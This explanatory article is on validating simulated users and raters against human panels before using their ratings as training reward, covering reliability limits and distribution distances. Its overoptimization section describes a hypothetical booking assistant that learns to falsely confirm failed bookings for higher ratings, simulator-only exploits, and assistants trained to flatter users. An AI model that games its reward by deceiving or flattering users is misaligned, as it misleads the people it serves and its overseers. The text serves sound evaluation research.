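# Checking simulated users against human panels before using them as a source of reward

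## What simulated raters do in conversational training

A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation. Developers of chat assistants use simulators to test their assistants and, increasingly, to train them. In training, the assistant holds thousands of conversations with the simulator, each conversation is rated, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to behave more often as it did in the highly rated ones. The rating may come from a simulated rater, which is a user simulator, or part of one, that scores the assistant as the user would. Because no real user takes part, someone has to check whether real users would have rated the same conversations the same way. The human panel is the group of people whose messages and ratings serve as the standard for that check.

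### The training loop

The underlying method is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number for what it did, and changes so as to receive higher numbers. At Tencent, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used it to train an assistant that comforts people, and their set-up shows every part of the loop. They prepared 500 scenarios on subjects such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. Each scenario supplies the simulator with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. One conversation then runs as follows:

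1. The simulator opens the conversation in character.
2. The assistant replies.
3. The simulator generates some reasoning about how the reply would make this person feel, and moves an emotion score up or down on a scale from 0 to 100.
4. The simulator writes the next message to fit the new score, the persona and the goal.
5. The two go on alternating until the conversation reaches its emotional goal, the score falls to zero, or ten turns have gone by.
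6. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the whole conversation.

After each batch of conversations, the training algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters, the roughly seven billion numbers that determine its output, to make replies from high-reward conversations more likely and replies from low-reward conversations less likely. The updated assistant then starts a new batch.

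Researchers call the assistant, regarded as a rule for choosing replies, the policy. For any conversation so far, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next reply, and training changes those probabilities. At Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, describe one exchange with two formulas, which in simplified notation are:

reply ~ π(· | history)

next user message ~ u(· | task, history, reply)

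The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", π is the policy and u is the simulator. Only the second line includes the task description, because the assistant must infer what the user wants from the messages. The goal of training is to find the π with the highest average reward over whole conversations, and the reward source is whatever supplies that reward.

The simulator stays fixed during training while the policy changes. Each reply affects what the simulator writes next, so the policy partly determines the conversations on which its reward depends. Training can therefore raise the reward by making the assistant more useful, or by steering the simulated user towards remarks that are easy to answer well.

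### Writing the user's turns and judging the assistant

A simulator can generate the user's turns and evaluate the assistant, two jobs that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats separately. In the Tencent set-up one model does both, but other projects divide the work. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), the simulator only writes messages. Two other language models grade the transcript afterwards from 0 to 10, and the mean grade is the reward. These judges are a source of reward but not simulated raters, because they grade against a rubric rather than predicting the rating the user would have given. Phan and colleagues also keep scoring separate from the simulator and use the task's own reward.

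In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) use one model both to simulate the user and to rate the assistant. Before each user message, the simulator writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply. It contains a first-person thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a note on whether the assistant followed the instruction, a label for the reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and, for critique or praise, a summary of a few words. The reward is the average rating over the conversation. The researchers added the private evaluation because people often don't say what they think of a reply. A user who finds an answer incomplete may just rephrase the request, so counting complaints in the messages would miss the dissatisfaction.

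There is no strong reason to expect a simulator that writes like a user to rate like one, and the way developers build simulators gives some reason to doubt it. The simplest method is to instruct an ordinary assistant model to play a user. The instruction that Suh and colleagues adopted tells the model to be vague at first, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes, all of which concerns how it writes. The other common method is to train a model on logs of real conversations to predict what the person typed next. These logs mostly lack ratings, so the model gets plenty of examples of how users write but almost none of how they rate. Naous and colleagues supplied the missing ratings by having another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, infer an evaluation for each of nearly 240,000 user turns. This is sensible, but it means that the ratings in the training data are one model's estimates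 of what people thought.

Consider a simulator whose messages nobody could tell from a real customer's: short, a bit impatient, with the order number missing. If it then gives 5 out of 5 to every conversation that ends politely, its messages are fine and its ratings are useless for training. Now consider a simulator that rates finished transcripts just as the human panel does, but hands over every detail in its opening message when it writes as the user. Its ratings are sound, and yet an assistant that practises on it will seldom need to ask a question. (Language models playing users do tend to be more cooperative than people.)

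Bad user turns change which situations the assistant is trained on, while bad ratings change what it learns to do in them. If a trained assistant disappoints real users, the developer needs to know which of the two went wrong, because better ratings won't help an assistant whose training included no vague requests.

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the human panel on a stated quantity, such as message length, average rating or the order in which users would rank two assistants. A claim that a simulator is "realistic" can't be tested unless it specifies a quantity, and it is little help to a developer deciding whether to train on the simulator's ratings. Zhou and colleagues combine several quantities into a single index, but they also report behaviour, task outcomes and ratings separately, because a simulator may resemble people as a user but not as a rater, or the reverse.

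### Why developers use simulators at all

One reason to train with simulated users is that conversations with people would take too long. Naous and colleagues drew 100,000 conversations from chat logs as starting points for training their assistant. At five minutes each, people would need more than 8,000 hours to hold that many conversations once, and the training algorithm needs several attempts from each starting point.

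Developers can train to some extent on their large stores of old conversations, but these logs only record how people responded to an earlier assistant's replies. As training changes the policy, it produces replies that nobody has responded to, and the next update has to wait until somebody does. A simulator shortens that wait. It can also run the same scenario against two versions of the assistant, which is hard to arrange with a person because they would start the second conversation having already had the first.

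The remaining way to get fresh responses is to release each version to the public and collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that such procedures are already in use. The objection is ethical as much as practical, because reinforcement learning works by trying things, and a partly trained assistant will try some bad ones on real users. Suh and colleagues list avoiding this as one of the advantages of simulation, since no one has to talk to an undertrained model. For an assistant meant for people in distress, protecting users may well be a better reason to use simulation than saving money.

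The case for simulators is good and doesn't depend on their accuracy. A developer might reasonably use a mediocre simulator to find crashes and obvious blunders, but that doesn't justify using it as the source of reward.

### What happens when the rating becomes the reward

Take an assistant that books flights. When a conversation ends, a simulated rater scores the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5, and that score is the reward. Early in training, ratings and service improve together: the assistant starts to ask for the travel date, confirms the price and stops repeating itself. Some bookings fail, however, because the booking system returns an error that the customer can't see. Suppose that a plain report of the error usually earns a 2. Once in a while the assistant writes that the flight is booked, and earns a 5. Training makes the reply that earned the 5 more likely. From then on the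 average rating keeps climbing, while the share of customers who actually have a seat does not. (Williams and colleagues built a booking environment much like this one, with a simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down in place of the 5-point score.)

This is overoptimization: training that keeps raising a stand-in score after the quantity it stands for has stopped rising. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats it as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)'s

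 standard case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Usage varies a little. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a course in which quality first levels off and later falls, whereas *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a higher stand-in score has to mean a lower true one. For checking a simulated rater the broader sense is more useful, since a developer who watches only the score is already misled when quality levels off.

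In the booking example, a real customer who rated the conversation the moment it ended would probably also give the false confirmation a 5. A simulated rater that perfectly matched end-of-conversation ratings would reproduce that 5, so comparing it with those ratings would not expose the problem. The solution is to ask people a different question, or to ask them later, such as after the day of the flight. A simulator-only exploit is a different failure, in which a reply pattern raises simulated ratings but not those of people. For instance, an assistant might end every message by announcing that the customer now feels fully understood. If the simulated rater scores that highly and customers find it strange, the fault lies in the simulator, and a comparison with people can reveal it.

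A rating needs more scrutiny when it is used as reward than when it is used to compare two finished assistants. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a small worked case. An assistant has three possible replies to a question, with true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before training, it gives the 0.9 and 0.6 replies 49% of the time each and the 0.4 reply 2% of the time. The score correctly ranks the 0.9 reply above the 0.6 reply, but a spurious component makes it rank the 0.4 reply highest.

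The flaw hardly matters for comparing finished assistants that write the bad reply this rarely, because a mistake on 2% of replies changes an average rating by a fiftieth of the mistake's size. But reinforcement learning makes the assistant more likely to write whatever scores highest. If the optimization is strong enough, the assistant gives the 0.4 reply nearly every time, and average acceptability falls from about 0.74 to about 0.4, even though the rater is no worse than before.

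A second source of pressure is that the assistant changes during training, while a developer can check a rater in advance only on conversations with existing assistants. Suh and colleagues note that as the policy changes, a simulator trained on human logs will meet conversation histories unlike any in those logs, and its messages may become unrealistic. The same worry applies to ratings, since a rater that was faithful on last month's assistant may not be faithful on the current one.

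Not every error is dangerous, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a score that equals the true one plus a constant. A rater that scores every reply one point too high still ranks the replies correctly, so training on it favours the right ones, even though its average overstates customer satisfaction by a point. An error in a reward source matters when it correlates with some behaviour that training can increase.

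### Ways of checking a simulated rater

Developers can compare how often simulated users and a human panel give each rating. They can take an experiment whose result with people is known, repeat it with simulated users, and check whether the same change in conditions moves the ratings by the same amount. They can recruit people who match the simulated users and compare the two groups on conversations that weren't used to build the simulator. They can also search for replies that raise simulated ratings, then test whether people like those replies too.

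How closely a simulated rater must match human raters depends on what its ratings are for. A rater that picks the better of two finished assistants nine times in ten might be good enough for choosing which one to study further, but it could still be a poor source of reward if its mistakes all favour the same kind of reply.

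## The human panel as the standard of comparison

Every check on a simulated rater treats the human panel's ratings as correct, but those ratings contain errors too. The panel is a sample of people who answered particular questions in particular conditions, usually for money. If they differ from the assistant's users, a simulator can match the panel perfectly and still be wrong about the users. Noise in the panel's ratings will also make a perfect simulator look inaccurate.

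### Recruiting people who resemble the users

Researchers usually recruit human panels through companies that keep lists of people willing to take paid studies online. The company sets quotas for characteristics such as age and education, and accepts volunteers until it has filled them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults this way for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, but some quotas went unfilled. People without a high school diploma made up 2.3% of the sample against a target of 10.6%, so about 24 people represented a tenth of the adult population. A developer can correct for this by counting each of their answers 4.6 times, but this also multiplies the effect of any unusual respondent among them.

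People also drop out. The recruiting firm counted 1,458 participants who finished the first round, and only 72% of them finished the second, two weeks later. Those who come back are plausibly more diligent than those who don't, and perhaps more consistent in their answers.

Quotas can't balance characteristics that nobody measured. People who join online research panels are comfortable with web forms and have probably used a chatbot before. For an assistant that helps nurses swap shifts, a sample of the hospital's nurses is far better than a nationally representative sample. A broad sample is also hard to get. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 members of an earlier panel of 1,500 people from 75 countries, and even that panel leaned towards white, Western and English-speaking participants.

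Paid participants may also have a chatbot answer for them. This makes a simulator look better than it is, because the simulator is a language model too, whereas careless people who click at random make it look worse. If a simulator matches 60% of real people's answers and 90% of chatbot answers, and a fifth of the panel's answers come from chatbots, the measured match is 66%. The risk is probably greater for the user's messages and written explanations than for ratings, since few people would consult a chatbot to choose a number from 1 to 5. Developers can look for pasted text and implausibly fast typing, or ask people to speak. Park and colleagues interviewed their participants by voice, which is harder to hand over to a chatbot, but used ordinary web forms for the survey questions.

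### Whose goals and whose ratings

Kirk and colleagues let participants choose their topics within a loose instruction to talk about anything, something that mattered to them, something controversial where they live, or their emotional wellbeing. Zhou and colleagues instead had 451 online workers play customers by following written instructions.

Assigned goals make comparison easier because the developer can give a person and a simulator the same task and knows in advance what a correct outcome looks like. But the person has nothing at stake. When the assistant refuses a refund, a real customer loses money, while a panelist playing the customer has finished the task and gets paid, so the two would probably give different ratings. The panelist also knows only what the instructions say, so a developer learns little from panels with assigned goals about users who are unsure what they want.

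When participants bring their own goals, they know whether an answer was useful to them. But their conversations then differ in subject as well as quality, so a low average may only mean that people asked hard questions. Kirk and colleagues dealt with this by showing each participant four assistants' replies to the same opening message, then having them continue with all four side by side. Personal goals are usually worth this extra work when the panel is used to check a rater that will supply reward, because people can be satisfied with an answer only if they wanted something from it.

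In both studies, participants rated their own conversations. A developer could instead hire outside readers to rate transcripts, which is cheaper and lets several people judge the same conversation. But the readers have to guess how the user felt, which is also what the simulator is meant to predict. For example, a user might ask for a dinner recipe and get a good one with aubergine, which she hates but hadn't mentioned. She might rate the reply 2 while outside readers rate it 5. A simulated rater that predicts 5 would match the readers' rating but not hers.

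Outside readers can judge correctness better than users can. If they had access to the booking system, they would catch the false flight confirmation that customers rate a 5. That is a reason to collect both kinds of rating and keep them separate, but the standard for a simulated rater is still the user's own rating.

### The human agreement limit

People don't rate the same thing the same way every time. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's ratings and the ratings they give the same things later. Between-rater reliability is the correlation between different people's ratings of the same things. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means neither helps to predict the other. The human agreement limit is the highest score a simulator could reach against people's ratings, given how well people agree with themselves or with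 each other.

The standard way to calculate it splits each rating into two parts:

rating = true opinion + noise

The noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the opinion. Reliability, written ρ, is then the share of the variance (the spread of the ratings) that comes from true opinions:

ρ = variance of true opinions / variance of ratings

If a person rates twice, the true opinion is the same both times and the noise is different, so the correlation between the two ratings is ρ. Now imagine a perfect simulator that outputs the true opinion with no noise at all. Its correlation with a single rating is

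variance of true opinions / (SD of true opinions × SD of ratings) = SD of true opinions / SD of ratings = √ρ

where SD is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. With a reliability of 0.49, a perfect simulator would reach a correlation of 0.70 and no more.

The same person's second rating would reach only 0.49, because both ratings contain noise. A simulator that predicts people's ratings as well as they repeat them is therefore "human-level" in a sense, but may still have plenty of room to improve.

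A developer can raise the limit by averaging several ratings of the same thing. If each rating has a reliability of 0.49 and the noise is independent, the average of four ratings has a reliability of about 0.79, and a perfect simulator would correlate with that average at 0.89.

Which reliability to use depends on what the simulator is meant to predict. Suppose test-retest reliability is 0.70 and between-rater reliability is 0.30. The gap comes from lasting differences in taste, such as one person's preference for short answers. If the simulator has no information about the individual, those differences are noise, and its correlation with that person's ratings can be at most √0.30, or about 0.55. With detailed information about the individual, the limit rises to √0.70, or about 0.84.

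The calculation also assumes that the noise on the two occasions is independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, test-retest reliability comes out too high. A longer gap lets them forget, but it also gives their opinions time to change. A person who gives everything a 5 out of politeness does so on both occasions, so the formula counts the politeness as true opinion.

### The study of 1,000 interviewed people

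Park and colleagues ran the best-known study that uses a human agreement limit. Each participant spent about two hours talking to an automated interviewer about their life and views, then answered a set of questions that included 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers gave each transcript to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and told it to answer as that person. Two weeks after first answering the questions, the participants answered them again.

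The simulations matched 68.85% of participants' survey answers, while participants matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. For each person, the researchers divided the simulation's match rate by the person's own, and these ratios averaged 0.85. The claim that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves refers to this average ratio, not to the share of answers matched.

The figure has travelled widely. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites it as background, and Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report it alongside a similar 88% from another project that simulated individuals. Meanwhile Park and colleagues have revised the study. They found that 27 of the survey questions nearly duplicated questions in the interview, and removed them. On the remaining 150, the GPT-4o simulations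 matched 65.6% of answers, for a ratio of 0.83. The revision's main results use a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5:

| Source of the prediction | Share of answers matched | Average ratio to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |
| Simulation with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Simulation with interview only | 69.4% | 0.88 |
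| Simulation with age, gender, race and politics only | 60.4% | 0.77 |

These ratios look less impressive next to a simple baseline. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer matched 57.2% of answers on a subset of 132 questions, where people's own consistency was 78.8%. This method ignores individual differences, yet its ratio is about 0.73. The interview is still valuable because it closes a little under half of the gap between the demographic simulation and people's own consistency, but "88%" is a poor measure of that improvement.

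The ratio of a simulator's accuracy to a person's consistency with themselves can also exceed 1. If someone asked the same question repeatedly would agree 80% of the time and disagree 20%, at random, two of their answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A simulator that always predicts "agree" is right 80% of the time, for a ratio of 1.18. The same happens with correlations. If reliability is 0.49, a perfect simulator's correlation with people's answers is the square root of that, 0.70, and dividing 0.70 by 0.49 gives 1.43.

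In the revised study, the simulation with interview and survey answers had an average ratio of 1.00 for scores on five personality traits, which suggests that it predicted people's scores as well as their own retest did. But its correlation with their scores was 0.86, against 0.95 for the retest, a shortfall that averaging the individual ratios had hidden. The researchers also used Spearman's correction to estimate how well the simulator would match people's scores if neither side were noisy. It divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, one for the people and one for the simulator, and it gave 0.88.

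The revised main text reports raw accuracy next to people's own consistency, and the ratios are now in the supplement. Developers who test simulated raters should do the same, and should also report the score of a method that uses no information about the individual.

Teams shouldn't assume that reliability figures from other tasks apply to opinions about a chat. In a subset of 200 participants, people repeated 80% of their survey answers but only 58% of their answers to single personality questions and 53% of their choices in games played for money. Opinions about a chat might be more or less steady than those choices. Asking some of the panel to rate the same conversations again would show which. Kirk and colleagues measured a self-consistency baseline for judgements of chat assistants, and their simulated users fell far below it.

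Hullman and colleagues argue that agreement in one setting, however close, can't guarantee that a simulator is free of systematic bias in another. This limit applies whichever way the simulator errs.

### How many ratings a panel needs

Suppose that a developer wants the panel's average rating on a five-point scale, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1. To know the average to within 0.1 either way, with 95% confidence, the number of independent ratings needed is

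n = (1.96 × 1.1 / 0.1)² ≈ 465

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence. Halving the margin to 0.05 would take four times as many.

"Independent" here means one rating from each of 465 people. Panels usually collect several per person because recruiting is expensive, but someone who rates generously once tends to do so again, so each further rating adds less information. If each person gives m ratings, and two ratings from the same person correlate at r, the total has to grow by a factor of

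1 + (m − 1) × r

With five ratings per person and r = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the developer needs about 1,023 ratings from 205 people. Each additional rating per person reduces the number of people needed by less, and with r = 0.3 the panel can't go below 140 people, however many ratings each person gives.

Comparing two assistants takes a larger panel. If separate groups rate them, estimating the difference between their average ratings to within 0.1 takes about 930 people in each group. If the same people rate both, and their two ratings correlate at 0.5, 465 people in total are enough. A developer who wants an equally precise average for each of six kinds of user needs six times as many people.

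A panel of 465 people is affordable. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for sessions averaging 52 minutes, and at that rate the panel would cost about £4,800 before fees. A larger panel can't fix poor recruitment, however. If the people who signed up are more patient than the assistant's users, adding more people like them makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

### Ratings now and effects weeks later

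A rating given straight after a conversation records how the user felt about it at the time. It can't show whether the advice later worked, whether a student could still solve the problem without help, or whether someone who enjoyed confiding in the assistant went on to talk less to friends. Having people rate the transcript again two weeks later won't provide this information either if they are still asked only how good the conversation was.

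A study by Kirk and colleagues suggests that the gap could matter. They compared an ordinary assistant with versions trained on people's preference ratings. The trained versions flattered users more and did more to build a personal relationship with them, and participants preferred these versions. The researchers warn that traits people reward in short-term ratings may harm them in the long run, though the study didn't measure that harm. As with the false flight confirmation, a closer match to the panel's ratings wouldn't prevent any such harm.

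Asking people about the outcome weeks later makes dropout a bigger problem. If 28% drop out within two weeks, as in the interview study, a developer who needs 465 follow-up answers should start with about 646 people. Recruiting extra people provides enough answers, but if the people the assistant let down are the least likely to reply, the follow-up average will still be too high.

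## Comparing the distributions of ratings

The cheapest check on a simulated rater is to give it the conversations that the human panel rated and count how often each side gives each rating. If the percentages agree when all users and situations are pooled, the simulator has a marginal match with the panel. Suppose the two sides produce these ratings on a five-point scale:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
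|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 3.45 |
| Simulated rater | 0% | 5% | 25% | 55% | 15% | 3.80 |

The simulated rater's scores are too high on average, with far too many 4s and no 1s. Researchers usually summarize differences like these in a single number, and the choice of measure matters.

### Total variation, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein

Total variation distance adds up the differences between the percentages, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum:

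TV = ½ × Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

p(k) is the share of the panel's ratings that equal k, q(k) is the simulator's share, and Σ sums over the five ratings. In the example, the formula gives ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.10) = 0.30, so 30% of the simulated ratings would have to change to match the panel's percentages.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each side with the average of the two, m(k) = ½ × (p(k) + q(k)):

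JS = ½ × Σ p(k) log₂(p(k)/m(k)) + ½ × Σ q(k) log₂(q(k)/m(k))

Each of the two sums is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts draws from another. The KL divergence of the panel from the simulator itself would be infinite, because some people gave a 1 and the simulator never does. Comparing with the average avoids this. In the example JS is about 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. (With natural logarithms the maximum is about 0.69, so JS figures from different papers aren't always comparable.)

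Neither measure depends on how far apart the ratings are, so swapping any two columns of the table would leave both results unchanged. If one simulator changes a tenth of all ratings from 5 to 4 and another changes a tenth from 5 to 1, both have a total variation distance of 0.10, though the second error is much worse.

Wasserstein-1 distance does respect the order of the scale. It is the least movement along the scale, averaged over all ratings, that would turn one distribution into the other. On a five-point scale it is easy to calculate from cumulative shares. If P(k) is the share of the panel's ratings that are k or lower, and Q(k) is the same for the simulator, then

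W₁ = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, for k from 1 to 4

The panel's cumulative shares for ratings 1 to 4 are 10, 25, 45 and 75%, and the simulator's are 0, 5, 30 and 85%. The differences are 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and −0.10, and their absolute values add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.55 scale points. Changing a tenth of the ratings from 5 to 4 produces a distance of 0.10 points from the original distribution, while changing them from 5 to 1 produces 0.40. Because it reflects how far ratings move, Wasserstein distance is the natural choice for ratings, while total variation suits unordered labels such as critique, praise and neutral.

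### A wrong centre and a wrong spread

In the example, the means differ by only 0.35 points, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.55. The simulator gives too few low ratings, which raises its mean by 0.45 points, and too few 5s, which lowers it by 0.10 points. These errors partly cancel in the difference in means (0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35), whereas Wasserstein distance adds them (0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55). The two measures are equal only when all the errors are in the same direction.

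The simulator's ratings are also too tightly bunched, with a standard deviation of 0.75 against the panel's 1.28. One way to separate the wrong centre from the wrong spread is to square each movement before averaging, which gives the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. This splits exactly into three parts:

squared distance = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + difference in shape

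0.65 = 0.12 + 0.29 + 0.24

By this calculation, the wrong centre accounts for about a fifth of the gap. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, split the ordinary Wasserstein distance differently. They compare the interval that holds the middle 50% of the simulator's ratings with the same interval for the panel, and do this for every other percentage too. If one interval lies inside the other, they count the whole difference as spread. If one would have to move to fit inside the other, they count that movement as a shift. In the example, both medians are 4 and the simulator's interval always lies within the panel's, so their method attributes the whole 0.55 to spread.

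The two splits disagree because one uses the mean as the centre and the other, in effect, uses the median. Subtracting 0.35 from every simulated rating would make the means equal, but it would raise the Wasserstein distance to 0.62 because it would also shift the half of the ratings that needed no correction. When the means differ, a constant correction may therefore not bring the distributions closer together.

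### Human-to-human baselines

Whether 0.55 points is a large distance depends on how much two groups of people would differ by chance. If researchers drew two groups of 100 at random from a population that rates like this panel, the groups would differ on average by about 0.11 in total variation and 0.19 points in Wasserstein distance. With 1,000 people in each group, the averages fall to about 0.035 and 0.06 points. Distances can't be negative, so chance differences don't cancel out, and even a perfect simulator would score above zero.

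The usual remedy is a split-half baseline. The developer divides the panel at random into two halves, measures the distance between their distributions of ratings, and repeats this many times. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, did this with 85 people who had answered a six-question scale measuring the belief that people get what they deserve and a questionnaire comparing gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans.

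Cummins then simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways. The settings varied in the language model, how random its output was or how much it reasoned, how much it knew about each person, and whether it answered the questions together or separately. All of these are choices that a careful researcher might defend. With scores rescaled so that 1 is the full range of the scale, the results for belief in a just world were:

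| Comparison | Average Wasserstein distance | Middle 95% of results |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the people with the other half | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Simulated people with real people | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |

The scale runs from 6 to 36, so the average simulation was off by 5.7 points, while two groups of people differed by 1.5. The worked example, rescaled in the same way, comes to 0.14. If anything, the baseline favoured the simulations, because halves of about 42 people differ more by chance than full samples of 85 would. On the gut-feelings scale the gap was smaller, with 0.07 for the simulations and 0.03 for the two groups of people.

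Some settings produced ratings as close to people's ratings as other people's were. But a setting that fitted one questionnaire was hardly more likely to fit the other. The correlation between the two distances was 0.12, and the data were compatible with zero. If a developer tries dozens of prompts and keeps the one that best matches the panel, some of that match will be luck. To keep that luck out of the reported distance, the developer can choose the settings on one part of the panel and measure the distance on another.

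### When two measures disagree

The choice of measure can also decide whether a simulator looks good. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, had six language models imitate a survey of 20 practitioners who deal with computer-security alarms. By Jensen-Shannon divergence, the models' answers looked close to the practitioners'. By chi-square divergence, most of the models fitted badly, and their ranking changed markedly. In the notation used above, chi-square divergence is

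χ² = Σ (q(k) − p(k))² / p(k)

Dividing by p(k) makes an error count more when few people chose that answer. The researchers turned both measures into agreement scores, 1 − JS and 1/(1 + χ²), on which 1 is perfect. If 1% of people and 11% of simulated people say yes to a question, the scores are about 0.96 and 0.50, respectively. If 50% of people and 60% of simulated people say yes, both scores are above 0.95.

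Both measures are valid. Chi-square is useful when rare answers matter, for instance if the few users who rate an assistant 1 are the ones who received dangerous advice. But in a survey of 20 people, each person is 5% of the sample, so the share choosing a rare answer depends mostly on chance, and chi-square magnifies errors in those shares. The original survey reported only percentages, which also meant nobody could split its respondents into halves to see how large either measure would be between groups of practitioners. Developers should pick the measure before they see the results and publish the percentages too, which fit on one line for a five-point scale.

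### Too little variety

In the worked example, the simulated rater puts 80% of its ratings on 3 and 4, compared with the panel's 50%. Studies of simulated people have repeatedly found this kind of bunching. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested language models on tasks from nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. Several research groups had repeated each experiment with people, so the baseline was the distance between human datasets. The models often reproduced the effect an experiment was designed to show, which is a separate test, but missed the distribution of answers. For LLaMA-70B, one of the better models, the wrong spread made up more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four of the nine experiments. In one stock-ordering task, people's orders covered a wide range, while the models' orders clustered on a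 few values.

Bunching is more worrying in a reward source than uniform generosity, which leaves the ranking of replies intact. If the simulator gives a 3 to every reply that people rate 1, 2 or 3, training on its ratings won't favor the ones that people rate 3.

Still, pooled percentages can't establish that this is happening. The panel's ratings might be spread out because some replies are better than others, or because people disagree about the same reply. If the spread comes entirely from disagreement, a simulator that always gives the average opinion would produce bunched ratings but still be a good source of reward, since training raises the average anyway. To separate the two causes, the developer needs several people to rate the same reply. A simulator that writes the user's messages does need to reproduce the differences between people, because an assistant has to cope with each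 kind of user rather than their average.

Bunching seems to come at least partly from the way developers turn language models into assistants. A base model has learned only to continue text. A post-trained model has had further training to follow instructions and be helpful, and almost every commercial chatbot is one. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 survey questions about the economy, each with four possible answers. The models did two tasks. In emulation, a model answered in its own words as one member of the public, many times over, and another language model sorted the replies into the four options. In estimation, the model stated directly what percentage of people would choose each option. The average Wasserstein distances from the real answers were:

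| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Giving every option 25% would score 0.582. Base models were better at simulating individuals, while post-trained models were mostly better at estimating the percentages, though the difference was negligible for the smallest pair. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger post-trained model, scored 0.267 at estimation. By one measure of shared phrasing, the answers from the post-trained models' simulated people were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as those from the base models. The base models' advantage looks smaller under total variation, where they beat the 25% guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons, against 20 of 21 under Wasserstein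 distance. Their answers tended to be near the right option but not on it.

This suggests asking a post-trained model what share of users would give each rating, instead of asking it to play one user and give one rating. The developer could use the average of the predicted distribution as the reward, and a different model could write the simulated user's messages. However, the case for this approach is extrapolated from opinion surveys. So much has been written about people's opinions of the economy that they may be easier to predict than opinions about a particular chat.

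Other remedies are less convincing. Making the output more random widens the spread of answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that tuning the randomness settings fairly consistently brought the models' answers closer to people's. But Grief-Albert and colleagues had already increased randomness for their post-trained models, and the repetition remained. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, asking the model to explain its reasoning first mostly shifted the average answer and had little effect on the spread.

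Developers also try to create variety by giving each simulated user a persona, a short description of who they are. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, checked six public collections of personas against a million people's answers to a personality questionnaire. All six came closer to the human distribution than a model without personas, but substantial gaps remained. The researchers then built their own collection in four steps:

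1. They had a language model write more than 160,000 personas from people's posts on blogs, Twitter and Reddit.
2. A model answered the questionnaire as each persona.
3. They estimated how common each persona's pattern of answers was among real people and among the personas, and kept the 70% of personas with the highest ratio of the first to the second.
4. They sampled from the remaining personas, favouring those whose answers would need the least movement to match real people's.

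Because the collection was selected to match that questionnaire, a close match on it is partly guaranteed. The collection also matched other surveys more closely than the public collections did, which is better evidence. A developer could apply the same selection to ratings of conversations, but would then need fresh ratings to test the result.

### Correlations between answers

A simulator can match the panel's distribution of answers to each question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half of the panel calls a reply accurate and the same half calls it friendly. If simulated users give each answer half of the time, independently, the simulator matches both percentages, but only a quarter of its users call the reply both accurate and friendly, compared with half of the panel. A reward that depends on the combination of answers would therefore be wrong.

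Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for this failure in answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. They compared two ways of making a small language model represent ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One was to instruct the model to answer as a member of the group, and the other was to fine-tune it (train it further) on Reddit posts by the group's members. They first measured how closely each method matched the real answers to 193 questions individually. Then they calculated which pairs of questions had answers that rose and fell together across the ten groups, and correlated the simulated pattern with the real one.

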